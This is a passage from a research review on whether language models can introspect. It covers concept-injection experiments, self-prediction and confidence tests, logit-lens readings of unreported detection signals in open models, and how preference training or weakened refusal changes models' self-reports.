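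The rise among the smaller models is more convincing, but much of it may not be introspection. Between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, the difference grows by 76 points, 55 of which come from fewer failures on control trials. A model can stop claiming odd experiences simply because it understands the question better. Under the influence of "fear", it could also pass by describing its processing as heavy and trapped, without noticing anything unusual.

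One person ran this project, using one model family and a judge they had calibrated themselves. The results also varied greatly by concept. Averaged over the three models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the difference was 66 points for "silence" and 17 for "ocean", so another four concepts could have given quite different results.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) mainly tested whether models could locate the injected sentence or pick the stronger of two injections, as in their other study. Making the model choose avoided both refusals and false positives. They used these tests because they had found that injections moved Llama 3.1 8B towards "yes" on factual questions exactly as much as on the question about injected thoughts.

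| Test of Llama models | Chance | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one of five sentences, best setting | 20% | at or below chance | about 65% | about 88% |
| Find one of ten sentences, best setting | 10% | 15.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Find one of ten sentences, average of all settings | 10% | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Pick the stronger injection, average of all settings | 50% | 30.2% | 41.6% | 44.1% |

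Performance clearly improves between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Above that, the effect of size depends on the measure. At their best settings, the two larger models both identify the right sentence out of ten every time, but averaged over all settings, both do only slightly better than chance. Average accuracy at comparing injection strengths rises with size but stays below 50%, perhaps because the strongest injections disrupted the answers.

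Google's Gemma 4 models also improved with size on the strength comparison. For abstract concepts, accuracy at the best setting rose from about 85% to 90% and then 95%. However, the largest model, with 26 billion parameters, uses only about 4 billion of them for any one token. *Latent Introspection* (2026) extended its injection tests to open models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, but results from a few models that also differ in training can't establish a trend with size.

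### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Injection is artificial, so how well a model detects it may have little to do with ordinary self-knowledge. Other tests don't alter the model's activations. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict details of their own or another model's answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while another model predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

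The open-weight model had the larger advantage, about 17 points against 13, so this test provides no evidence that frontier models introspect better than open ones. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points. Binder and colleagues attribute this to its weaker general capability, which is possible, but the evidence comes from only one model. Even the stronger models failed when they had to predict something about a long answer.

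Later tests on small models mostly found that a model has no advantage in predicting or explaining its own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how they and each other behave when a prompt changes. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that the explaining model's general capability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour.

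These results differ from Binder's in tasks and training as well as model size, so size may not explain the contrast. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports the opposite result. A model's explanations of its own answers helped a third model predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. The advantage appeared in every model family tested, including Gemma 3, whose models don't write out private reasoning that could have given them extra information.

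But a model may predict its own behaviour well only because its predictions and its behaviour come from the same learned habits. Suppose two models have learned slightly different habits from their training data. If each answers questions about "my behaviour" by describing what seems natural to it, each will be right about itself more often than about the other, without examining any internal state. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that controls for this effect.

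They gave 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. First they measured directly which sentence a model favours:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Here $P(S)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. Then they asked the model which sentence was better English, and calculated $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ in the same way from the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences. For every pair of models A and B, they checked how well A's answers predicted B's direct preferences. If A has access to its own preferences, its answers should predict those preferences better than they predict the preferences of a nearly identical model. The 21 models included such nearly identical models, copies of Olmo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start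 training.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's answers matched the direct preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own preferences no better than that similarity would predict. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. A separate analysis of the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters or more, also found no advantage, which is evidence against the idea that this kind of self-access appears as models get larger.

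These tests measure what Lindsey calls self-modelling, so a model could fail them and still detect an injected thought. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) also tests self-modelling, but its comparison includes much newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, then asked it to predict those rates. When models were given a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But models' predictions of what "capable AI agents in general" would do correlated more strongly with their own behaviour (0.28), and the predictions other models made about themselves correlated with it more strongly still (0.35).

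On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' predictions from a description were 0.02 better than those of smaller models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement can't be ruled out. When frontier models were given the questions, though, their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. This suggests that they are better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not how they themselves differ from other assistants.

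### Confidence and other states

Another approach tests whether a model acts on its own uncertainty. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed the idea from experiments on animals, which can't describe their mental states but can decline a test when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model first takes a test of several hundred hard questions. It then sees the same questions again and can either answer each one or pass it to a teammate, whose earlier record it is shown. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong.

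It could also pass on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the influence of visible cues. With one cue, the formula is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

where $x$ is whether the model chose to answer, $y$ is whether it got the question right the first time, and $z$ is a cue such as the length of the question. If $x$ and $y$ correlate at 0.4 but each correlates at 0.5 with the cue, the partial correlation is only 0.2. Ackerman controlled for several cues at once, including topic and, where possible, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

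The highest partial correlation among 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. Newer and stronger models generally did better, and this trend was statistically significant on three of the four sets. This is the best support for the capability explanation from any test without injection. But GPT-5 did poorly, perhaps because it was reluctant to delegate. Opus 4.1, which had the best results in Lindsey's injection test, was also disappointing, and it often contradicted itself when allowed to explain its choices.

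Only Sonnet 3.5 used delegation well enough for the team to outscore both of its members, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. An earlier report on the project, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, lists five models with a significant result on all four sets, including DeepSeek's open-weight model. Claude models did better than their general capability would suggest, Gemini models did worse than theirs would suggest, and GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. Ackerman suspects that post-training accounts for some of these differences.

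In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question again without its earlier answer, is told that the answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. To do this, it has to work out what it would have said. Models also change their answers when the wording changes, so Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told only that its earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". Newer and larger models tended to do better on this test too, but only three passed every check for other strategies, such as adding randomness, on both sets of questions. All three were from OpenAI, and one was the small, inexpensive GPT-4o Mini.

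Knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model better at judging what it knows. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tests how well four models' confidence indicates whether their answers are right. On one set of trivia questions, the more accurate models tended to do worse on this measure. On another set, accuracy and this measure were unrelated, and the ranking of the models was unstable.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) came closer to testing reports of a current internal state. They asked eight open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9. They compared the ratings with probes trained to read the same four states from the activations. Probe readings taken before the question explained on average only 2% of the variation in the ratings, even in the cases where the two were clearly related. Readings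 taken after the question explained almost 14%, but asking had changed the state that the probes measured.

A happiness rating should also follow the happiness probe more closely than the other three probes, but most ratings didn't show this pattern. Larger models' ratings were no better in this respect, and were no more closely linked to the model's state before the question. The probes might be imperfect measures of the states, although steering along their directions changed the models' behaviour as expected.

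### Other abilities that grow with size

Larger models may score higher on introspection tests because they are better at answering questions. Song and colleagues found direct evidence of this in a test of grammar, where asking models which sentence was grammatical was less accurate than comparing sentence probabilities for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but more accurate for larger ones. The small models had learned the grammar but were worse at using it to answer questions. A small model in an injection test could similarly have information about its own state but have trouble reporting it.

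The answer format can determine whether a trend with model size appears. Zou and colleagues asked models to locate an injection among ten labelled words, and tried several kinds of label.

| Labels | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in order | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Number words in shuffled order | 58% | 27% | 39% |

Accuracy rises with model size when the format uses digits in order, but the smallest model does best when it uses shuffled number words. The same procedure produced the injections in both cases, so the drop for the two larger models can't mean they had lost the ability to detect injections. These models come from different families, but a sweep within one family that used a single format could be misleading in the same way.

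General ability also helps a model guess without introspecting. A stronger model is better at recognising hard questions and predicting what AI assistants usually do, and it may be better at working out what an experimenter expects. Ackerman's controls remove some of this advantage, but visible cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's earlier success. Size made no detectable difference to self-knowledge in the tests by Song and Blandfort, which control most closely for outside knowledge.

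Injection tests also require a model to stay coherent, and a small model's replies may become garbled before the injection is strong enough for it to notice. Choosing the best strength for each model wouldn't solve this. Opus 4.1 may therefore have led partly because it tolerates stronger injections. Comparing models at strengths that equally impair their answers to unrelated questions would show how much of its lead remains.

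## Do open models hold a signal that they do not report?

A model can answer "no" in every trial and still give "yes" a slightly higher probability when a researcher has injected a concept. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), Theia Vogel looked for this effect by reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model. Vogel, now publishing as Theia Pearson-Vogel, and three colleagues extended the work in *Latent Introspection* (revised November 2026). They conclude that the model contains information about injections that does not normally appear in its answers.

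### Removing the injection before the question

To separate the injection from the answer, Vogel used the KV cache, the stored numbers through which attention draws on earlier positions.

1. The model reads a message in which a researcher explains that they can inject thoughts, followed by a scripted reply that consists of a pair of brackets. Meanwhile, software adds a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64.
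2. The software removes the vector but keeps the stored numbers.
3. The model reads the question, which asks whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message, and a scripted opening to its answer, "The answer is".
4. The researcher reads off the probability that the next word is "yes" or "no".

Unlike in Lindsey's experiment, the vector is removed before the question is asked. The model also cannot infer an injection from its own odd replies, because it has not written any. The text is identical with and without an injection, so any difference in the answer must come from traces the injection left in the stored numbers.

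The prompt contradicts itself. It states that half the trials are controls, then states that the current message contains an injection, even when it doesn't. A correct "no" therefore contradicts that second statement.

### What the injection changed

Vogel first injected "cat" and varied the text that accompanied the explanation. The last column of the table compares the odds of "yes", $p/(1-p)$, with and without the injection.

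| Added text | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.52% | 3.5 |
| Document about introspection | 0.76% | 53.1% | about 150 |
| Same document, wrong location given | 3.3% | 22.3% | 8 |
| Mock-Latin filler of equal length | 0.02% | 4.2% | about 220 |

The document tells the model that it can introspect, contrary to what it may have heard. It explains how attention gives later positions access to earlier activations and ends with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. In the third row, the prompt falsely says that the injection affects only the space between the brackets.

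Vogel concludes that the document's content matters, because filler of the same length raised "yes" to only 4.2%. Measured by the odds of "yes", however, the filler increased the injection's effect at least as much as the document did, probably because both texts were part of the injected message and gave the vector many more positions to affect. The document's content may have helped mainly by making the model more likely to say "yes" overall, so that a similar effect became visible. This comparison covers only one concept, though, and the filler's tiny baseline makes its odds ratio imprecise.

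The later study used nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music) and made ten versions of each vector. Without added text, injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the document, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. These averages may be somewhat inflated because the team chose the concepts partly for how well the model detected them, according to its summary on the forum LessWrong.

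Vogel also searched for the range of layers that produced the most "yes" answers for "cat". Injecting in layers 18 to 33 with the document raised the probability of "yes" to 89% for "cat" and 73% for "bread", which the search had not used. When asked what it was thinking about, the model no longer talked about cats, even with the "cat" vector still on in these layers. The model could therefore detect an injection too weak to change what it talked about.

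### Controls

Injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything, as Hahami and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025). When the model was given the accurate description of the experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, such as whether water contains hydrogen. But, as with Lindsey's control questions, the model could be so certain of these answers that even a considerable bias toward "yes" would barely change them.

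Injection also shifted the answers to four questions that often confuse models, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. These answers moved more than the answers about injected thoughts with several combinations of wording and added text, but less with the document about introspection, where the answers about injected thoughts moved by 39.1 points. Some of the apparent detection may therefore be a general effect of injection on answers the model is unsure about.

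Vectors of the same length but random direction had much less effect. Across sixteen prompts, they raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, against 21.1 for concept vectors. Their largest effect was 10.9 points, on a prompt where concept vectors produced 45.1. So the length of the added vector alone can't explain the result.

Better controls also overturned one of Vogel's early findings. Vogel had tested a copy of the model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code, which made it behave badly in many unrelated ways. When this copy processed the first message and the original model answered the question, "yes" rose from 0.8% to 6.0% with the document, which Vogel took as detection. In the later study, the same swap moved answers to debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, by 11.9 points on average, but answers about introspection by only 0.8 points.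 The team no longer interprets the result as detection.

### Reading the middle layers

To find where the signal arises, Vogel and the later team used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an intermediate layer. For the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, it calculates

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

where norm rescales the activation, $W_U$ converts it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese one.

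Although the injection ended at layer 42, no signal appeared until about layer 48. The gap between injected and ordinary trials was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% under injection in the best conditions. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B showed a similar late drop.

In Vogel's earlier plots, however, the probability of "yes" rose in two stages. The first, around layers 46 to 52, appeared only with a strong injection and a long prompt. The second, which peaked around layers 60 to 62, appeared in every condition and, to a lesser extent, without any injection. So a high probability of "yes" in these layers is a sign of detection only if it is higher in injected trials than in ordinary ones.

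In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in the two largest open models they tested. In trials where the model coherently denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and it fell again in later layers. On unrelated questions to which the answer is no, injection mostly lowered the ratio, which is good evidence that the rise in the middle layers is not just a general push towards "yes".

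### How much does the signal say about the concept?

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could not name injected concepts unaided. When Vogel wrote the start of the model's answer so that it claimed to detect a thought, the probability of the word "cat" reached only about 0.5% in any layer. The later study therefore gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection", in a new order each time, and asked for a number. The answer is a digit, so a vector that only makes the word "bread" more likely can't produce it.

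The team measured success by mutual information, which is how much the chosen concept reveals about the injected one:

$$I = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} q(k \mid c)\,\log_2\frac{q(k \mid c)}{q(k)}$$

Here $q(k \mid c)$ is the probability that the model chooses concept $k$ after concept $c$ is injected, and $q(k)$ is the probability that it chooses $k$ on average. If the injection doesn't affect the choice, the two probabilities are equal and the result is zero. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, which is like narrowing nine concepts down to about three.

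With the accurate description and the document about introspection, the figure was 1.05 bits. The next table gives the choices this figure is based on, read at layer 62 and excluding the "no injection" option.

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
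| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The average success rate is about 30%, where guessing would give 11%. Most of the correct answers come from two concepts, which the model also chose for most of the other concepts. It almost never identifies "cats" or "bread", Vogel's original examples of detection. Consistent mistakes also raise mutual information, so the 1.05 bits do not measure how often the model names the concept correctly.

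Even so, pure noise could not produce these choices, because the stored numbers must retain something about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald accept this but object that the effects of an injection could persist without the model recognising them. Injecting "truth" might leave the same kind of trace as a passage about truth, and the model would then choose "truth" from the list in either case. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and suggest calling what they measure "concept-specific intervention reporting".

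They also suggest that detection and identification may depend on a common ability, because prompts that produced more "yes" answers under injection also tended to give higher mutual information ($r = 0.68$). But this comparison does not account for false positives, and the two larger models showed no reliable relation. The 1.66 bits came from a prompt on which detection was no better than chance, so the model carried information about which concept a researcher had injected but could not reliably report whether an injection had occurred. This is the opposite of detecting an injection but only guessing at the concept, for example "apple".

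### The prompts that work best

If the document helps by teaching the model how introspection could work, accurate explanations should do better than vague or false ones. The November version tests this with 24 prompts, which combine four descriptions of the experiment with six options for added text, one of which is no text. One description is accurate, and another gives a false account in which the researcher retrained the model's weights. A third is vague and includes the question "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" The fourth uses poetic language about echoes. The added texts include a poetic passage about attention, a history of introspection in human psychology, and a cheerful piece about growing vegetables on a balcony.

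The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy with and without an injection. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Description | Added text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Accurate | None | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Accurate | Document about introspection | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Vague | Mock-Latin filler | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Accurate | None | 55% |
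| Qwen2.5 72B | Accurate | Document about introspection | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | False | Poetic passage | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Accurate | None | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Accurate | Document about introspection | 37.9% |

The true and false descriptions worked about equally well on the 32-billion-parameter model, so it does not seem to identify what kind of change the researchers made. This seems to conflict with Vogel's earlier finding that a false location reduced detection, unless the location mattered because the model used it to find the change. On Qwen2.5 72B with the accurate description, every added text raised accuracy, to between 79% and 94%, and the document about introspection did not stand out from the others. Singh and colleagues had found that this model almost never reported an injection, so their result may have depended on a short prompt.

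The vague question works well partly because it is easier. A model in which the concept of bread is active can truthfully say that a concept seems salient without detecting that anyone put it there. The question is therefore a poor test of whether models detect interference, but it may still be a fair test of whether a model can report which concepts are active, however they got there.

The result for Llama 3.3 70B is the hardest to reconcile with the team's interpretation. With the document, the model reported an injection in 97% of cases where there was none, and the balanced accuracy implies that a real injection lowered this rate to about 73%. With the accurate description and the poetic passage, the 32-billion-parameter model also said "yes" less often after an injection, falling from around 50%. A detection signal should make "yes" more likely whatever the starting rate. A disturbance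 that weakens any firm answer would explain Llama's drop from 97%, but not the smaller model's drop from around 50%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer two possible reasons why vague wording works. Talk of a model's internals may trigger a learned denial, which the vague and poetic questions avoid. Or "what seems prominent right now" may be closer to something the model already represents than "what was done to my activations". The first explanation fits the finding that, with the poetic description, mutual information was lowest with the document about AI introspection (1.21 bits) and highest with the history of human introspection, which never mentions AI. But a trained denial can't be the whole explanation across models, because the document about AI introspection made Llama claim injections almost every time.

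### Suppression or ordinary final processing?

The signal's drop in the last layers looks like suppression of information the model could otherwise report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues list three possible causes: post-training that discourages unusual claims, expectations about AI learned from ordinary text, and a cautious default on unfamiliar questions. They did not test any of these, nor did they alter the last layers to see whether the signal would then reach the answer.

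The logit lens itself could create part of the pattern. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, not whether the model uses it or will say it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically overstates the probability of some words until the very end of the network, and warns against reading the sequence of predictions as the model revising its answer. If this overstatement were the same with and without an injection, it would not create the difference between the two conditions, but it could exaggerate how close the model came to saying "yes".

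Models also routinely make large revisions to their predictions from layer to layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers tend to predict common words, which later layers replace using more context. These early revisions matter less here because the signal is strongest only a few layers from the end. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) is more relevant. It reports that, in every model studied, the final layers had the highest density of neurons that lower the probability of particular words. These neurons may remove unsuitable words or adjust the model's confidence, and they would do so on any subject.

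For comparison, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models how often a letter appears in a word. The models did little better than guessing among three answers, although probes could read the count from their activations. By replacing activations one component at a time, the researchers found that parts of the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer. This happened in both base and post-trained models, and presumably none of them was trained to deny that it can count letters. Suppression in the last layers therefore doesn't have to come from training a model to deny an ability.

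Two details of the Qwen results also favour a general process. First, the probability of "Yes" falls in the last two layers even without an injection. Second, mutual information falls in the same layers, although its calculation leaves out the "no injection" option. A mechanism that only moved the model towards denying an injection would not change the relative probabilities of the nine concepts, so mutual information would stay the same. Something else must be reducing the differences between the concepts, or the logit lens must be measuring them inaccurately.

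There is better evidence that a separate step determines whether a model reports what it has detected, but this evidence comes from earlier layers. Zou and colleagues studied attention heads, the units that carry out attention, in their word-location task. In trials with an injection, they replaced the outputs of 32 middle-layer heads, at most about 4% of each model's total, with outputs from trials without an injection. The models then answered "none" more often, even when one or two heads in a later layer still supplied the position of the injection. In another test, the middle heads received signals from an injection at one word and the later heads from an injection at a different word. The models named the word signalled by the later heads in 38 to 40% of trials and the word signalled by the middle heads in 3 to 5%.

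So these models can carry the location of an injection without reporting it. The experiment doesn't show that they normally suppress it, because replacing the middle heads' outputs may remove evidence of an injection rather than add a denial. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* comes closer to showing a default denial in Gemma 3 27B. Macar and colleagues found components that promote "no" unless earlier components that respond to injections switch them off. This happens about 70% of the way through the model, which would be around layer 45 in a 64-layer model, shortly before Qwen's signal appears and well before it fades.

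The shifts in output probability are therefore stronger evidence of an unreported signal than the late drop. The team suggests on LessWrong that Lindsey's 20% may likewise be a lower bound on the signal inside Claude, but that assumes Claude has a similar hidden signal, which outsiders can't check. On the open models, researchers could test for suppression by stopping the last few layers from lowering the probability of "yes". If the models then reported injections when there were some and not when there were none, those layers would be suppressing a usable signal. If the probability of "yes" rose equally in both cases, the layers would only be correcting a tendency to say it too often.

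## Does post-training suppress self-report or make it possible?

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al.) calls comparing a base model with the assistant made from it the most direct test of whether post-training suppresses the signal the paper found. Base models are worse at reporting injections than assistants, which suggests that post-training does more than teach models to deny inner states. But when researchers weakened an open model's tendency to refuse requests, which it had learned in post-training, it detected injections about six times as often.

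### Base models

Lindsey ran the injection test on some of Anthropic's base models. They often claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none, and none scored above zero. But the scoring was harsh, because a model's score was the share of injection trials in which it named the right word minus the share of trials without an injection in which it claimed to detect a thought. A base model that said "yes" more often after an injection, but usually named the wrong word, would still score below zero.

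Macar and colleagues made a fairer comparison with Gemma 3 27B by counting every "yes", whether or not the model named the right word. The base model answered "yes" in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one, depending on the injection's strength. The post-trained model, at its best layer and strength, answered "yes" in 38.2% of trials with an injection and in none without one. Post-training therefore eliminated false reports while hardly changing how often the model reported real injections.

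That zero applies only to trials numbered 1 to 10. Some numbers outside this range made the post-trained model invent thoughts. When the prompt included "Trial 30", the model reliably claimed to detect apples.

The base model read the conversation as plain text, with "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of each turn, which might have put it at a disadvantage. With the same kind of plain text, the post-trained Gemma detected fewer injections than in its usual chat format but still had no false positives, even when the researchers removed the speakers' labels or swapped their roles. It started reporting thoughts that hadn't been injected when the researchers turned the conversation into a story about an AI, or called the speakers Alice and Bob. A base model may likewise treat the whole test as a document in which an AI could well report an injected thought.

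A base model that fails this test may still have usable information about its own activations. At its best settings, Rubin's base model could usually pick out the altered sentence, although it did not have to decide whether anything had been altered. Post-training may therefore teach a model to make that decision using information the base model already has.

### What preference training adds

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give a higher probability to each word of a good answer, but it sees no examples of what to avoid. Preference training also shows it a worse answer to the same request and teaches it to favour the better one. The method used for Olmo, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

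$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(y_w)$ and $\pi(y_l)$ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, and $\pi_0$ gives the corresponding probabilities from a frozen copy made before the training. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model should move from the copy. At the start, the two ratios are equal and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer about 150 times more likely and the rejected one 150 times less likely, the bracket comes to 10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.31.

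Macar and colleagues gave the injection test to checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B from every stage of training. The base and supervised checkpoints often reported injections that had not happened. After preference training, false positives fell to about zero while the model still detected some real injections. Reinforcement learning came later, so it can't have caused this change.

To find out which part of preference training mattered, the researchers trained the supervised checkpoint further in several ways, using the same 5,000 pairs of answers. The second column of the table shows the rate of "yes" with an injection minus the rate without one, in percentage points.

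| Further training of Olmo 3.1 32B | Difference | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised checkpoint) | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Preference training | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Preference training, labels shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Preference training, labels reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Preference training applied directly to the base model | +8.4 | 2.4% |

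Supervised training on the preferred answers did not help, so good examples alone are not enough. In the shuffled run, each pair's "preferred" and "rejected" labels had a 50% chance of being swapped. The model was trained on the same texts and the same kind of comparison but with no consistent preference, and the effect disappeared. Macar and colleagues conclude that the contrast between answers is the main cause. But the shuffled and reversed runs also contrasted answers, so the contrast works only if it consistently favours the better one.

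Scoring could explain the negative differences, so they don't mean that these models detected injections and reported the opposite. The automated judge counted garbled replies as "no", and injections can garble replies. A model that often says "yes" whether or not there is an injection would therefore be scored "yes" less often on injection trials, making the difference negative. The same problem could hide a weak ability in the supervised checkpoint.

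Preference training also made less difference to naming than to false positives. The model detected and named the concept in 7.0% of trials after preference training and 4.6% after supervised training on the preferred answers, and each figure is uncertain by almost one percentage point. Most of the improvement in the main score came from the model no longer reporting thoughts on empty trials.

The preference data did not have to be about inner states. Macar and colleagues sorted it into eight domains, including mathematics, code, safety and multilingual tasks, and found that removing any one of them left a difference of at least 8.3 points. Training on a single domain produced a difference of between 3.8 points (safety) and 14.9 points (multilingual tasks). Removing the safety examples reduced the difference slightly, from 14.4 to 11.5 points, when it should have increased it if those examples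 were teaching the model to deny inner states. However, the examples that teach denial might be in other domains, and 5,000 pairs may be too few to teach a firm habit.

These results count against a strict version of the missing-training explanation, in which models report their states only after training aimed at self-report. Ordinary preference training was enough to produce some correct reports. Perhaps repeated training to avoid worse answers makes a model less likely to accept whatever a question suggests, so that it answers "yes" only with some internal evidence. Macar and colleagues did not find out how the change happens.

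The effect also depends heavily on the training settings. The 14.4-point difference vanished when $\beta$ was 0.5 instead of 0.1. When the researchers applied preference training to the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the best of three settings gave a difference of 4.6 points and another gave −4.9. Google's post-trained version reached 38.2. Most of Gemma's ability on this test must therefore come from parts of Google's training that outsiders can't reproduce, such as other data or additional stages.

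### Weakening the tendency to refuse

Post-training also teaches models to refuse some requests. Macar and colleagues suspected that this makes a model deny having thoughts even when it has detected an injection, so they took the post-trained Gemma 3 27B, weakened its tendency to refuse, and repeated the test.

| Gemma 3 27B at strength 2 | Original | Refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" with an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
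| "Yes" without an injection | 0% | 7.3% |
| Detected and named | 4.6% | 24.1% |

Part of this increase comes from the choice of injection strength. The researchers used strength 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths, but the original did best at strength 4, where it detected 38.2% of injections. After subtracting false positives, the altered model's advantage over the original at its best is about 18 points instead of 46.

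In signal detection terms, the altered model's hit and false positive rates correspond to a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.8. Suppose the original model had the same sensitivity but was so reluctant to say "yes" that it did so in only one empty trial in a thousand. It would then report about 10% of injections, close to the actual 10.8%. So the alteration may have made the model more willing to report injections it could already detect, without making it better at detecting them. This is what the trained-denial explanation predicts, but the calculation can't confirm it, because a false positive rate that low is hard to measure and the model's sensitivity varies greatly between concepts.

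The extra detections also seem to be about as good as the original ones. The original model named the right concept in 43% of the trials in which it said "yes", and the altered model in 38%. Since the injection continued during the reply, many of these names may have come directly from the vector. But if the altered model had just been agreeing with the researcher more readily, it should also have said "yes" more often on empty trials.

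The altered model's 24.1% is slightly above the 20% that Lindsey reported for Opus 4.1. The two studies used similar prompts, vectors and judge instructions, but Opus 4.1 had no false positives and the judges were different models. The comparison still counts against a simple capability explanation, because a much smaller model got a similar score after its post-training was partly undone.

The result also held to some extent in four other open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. At the best setting for each of the five models, the difference between the two "yes" rates grew by 14.6 points (Olmo 3.1 32B) to 58.2 points (Gemma). Random changes of the same size to the models mostly didn't help. These figures are less reliable than the main result because each setting had only ten empty trials, and a model that passed all ten could still have a false positive rate of about a quarter. Olmo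 hardly improved on average across the settings at strength 2.

The experiment doesn't prove that denial was the obstacle, because refusing a request is different from denying an inner state. Macar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, giving the same five models further preference training on about 1,000 pairs of answers. In one version, the preferred answers affirmed having inner states such as emotions, and the rejected ones denied them. In another, the preferred answers said that the model did not feel as humans do but had something that played the same role.

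At strength 2, the second wording improved detection in all five models, and the first improved it in all except Ministral 8B. False positives stayed close to zero. Training the models to write emotionally, without changing what they claimed about themselves, increased detections and false positives. Training them to sound less certain had no effect. The improvement therefore seems to depend on what the models learned to say about inner states, not on their tone. Supervised training on the same answers did not work, and often made models report thoughts indiscriminately.

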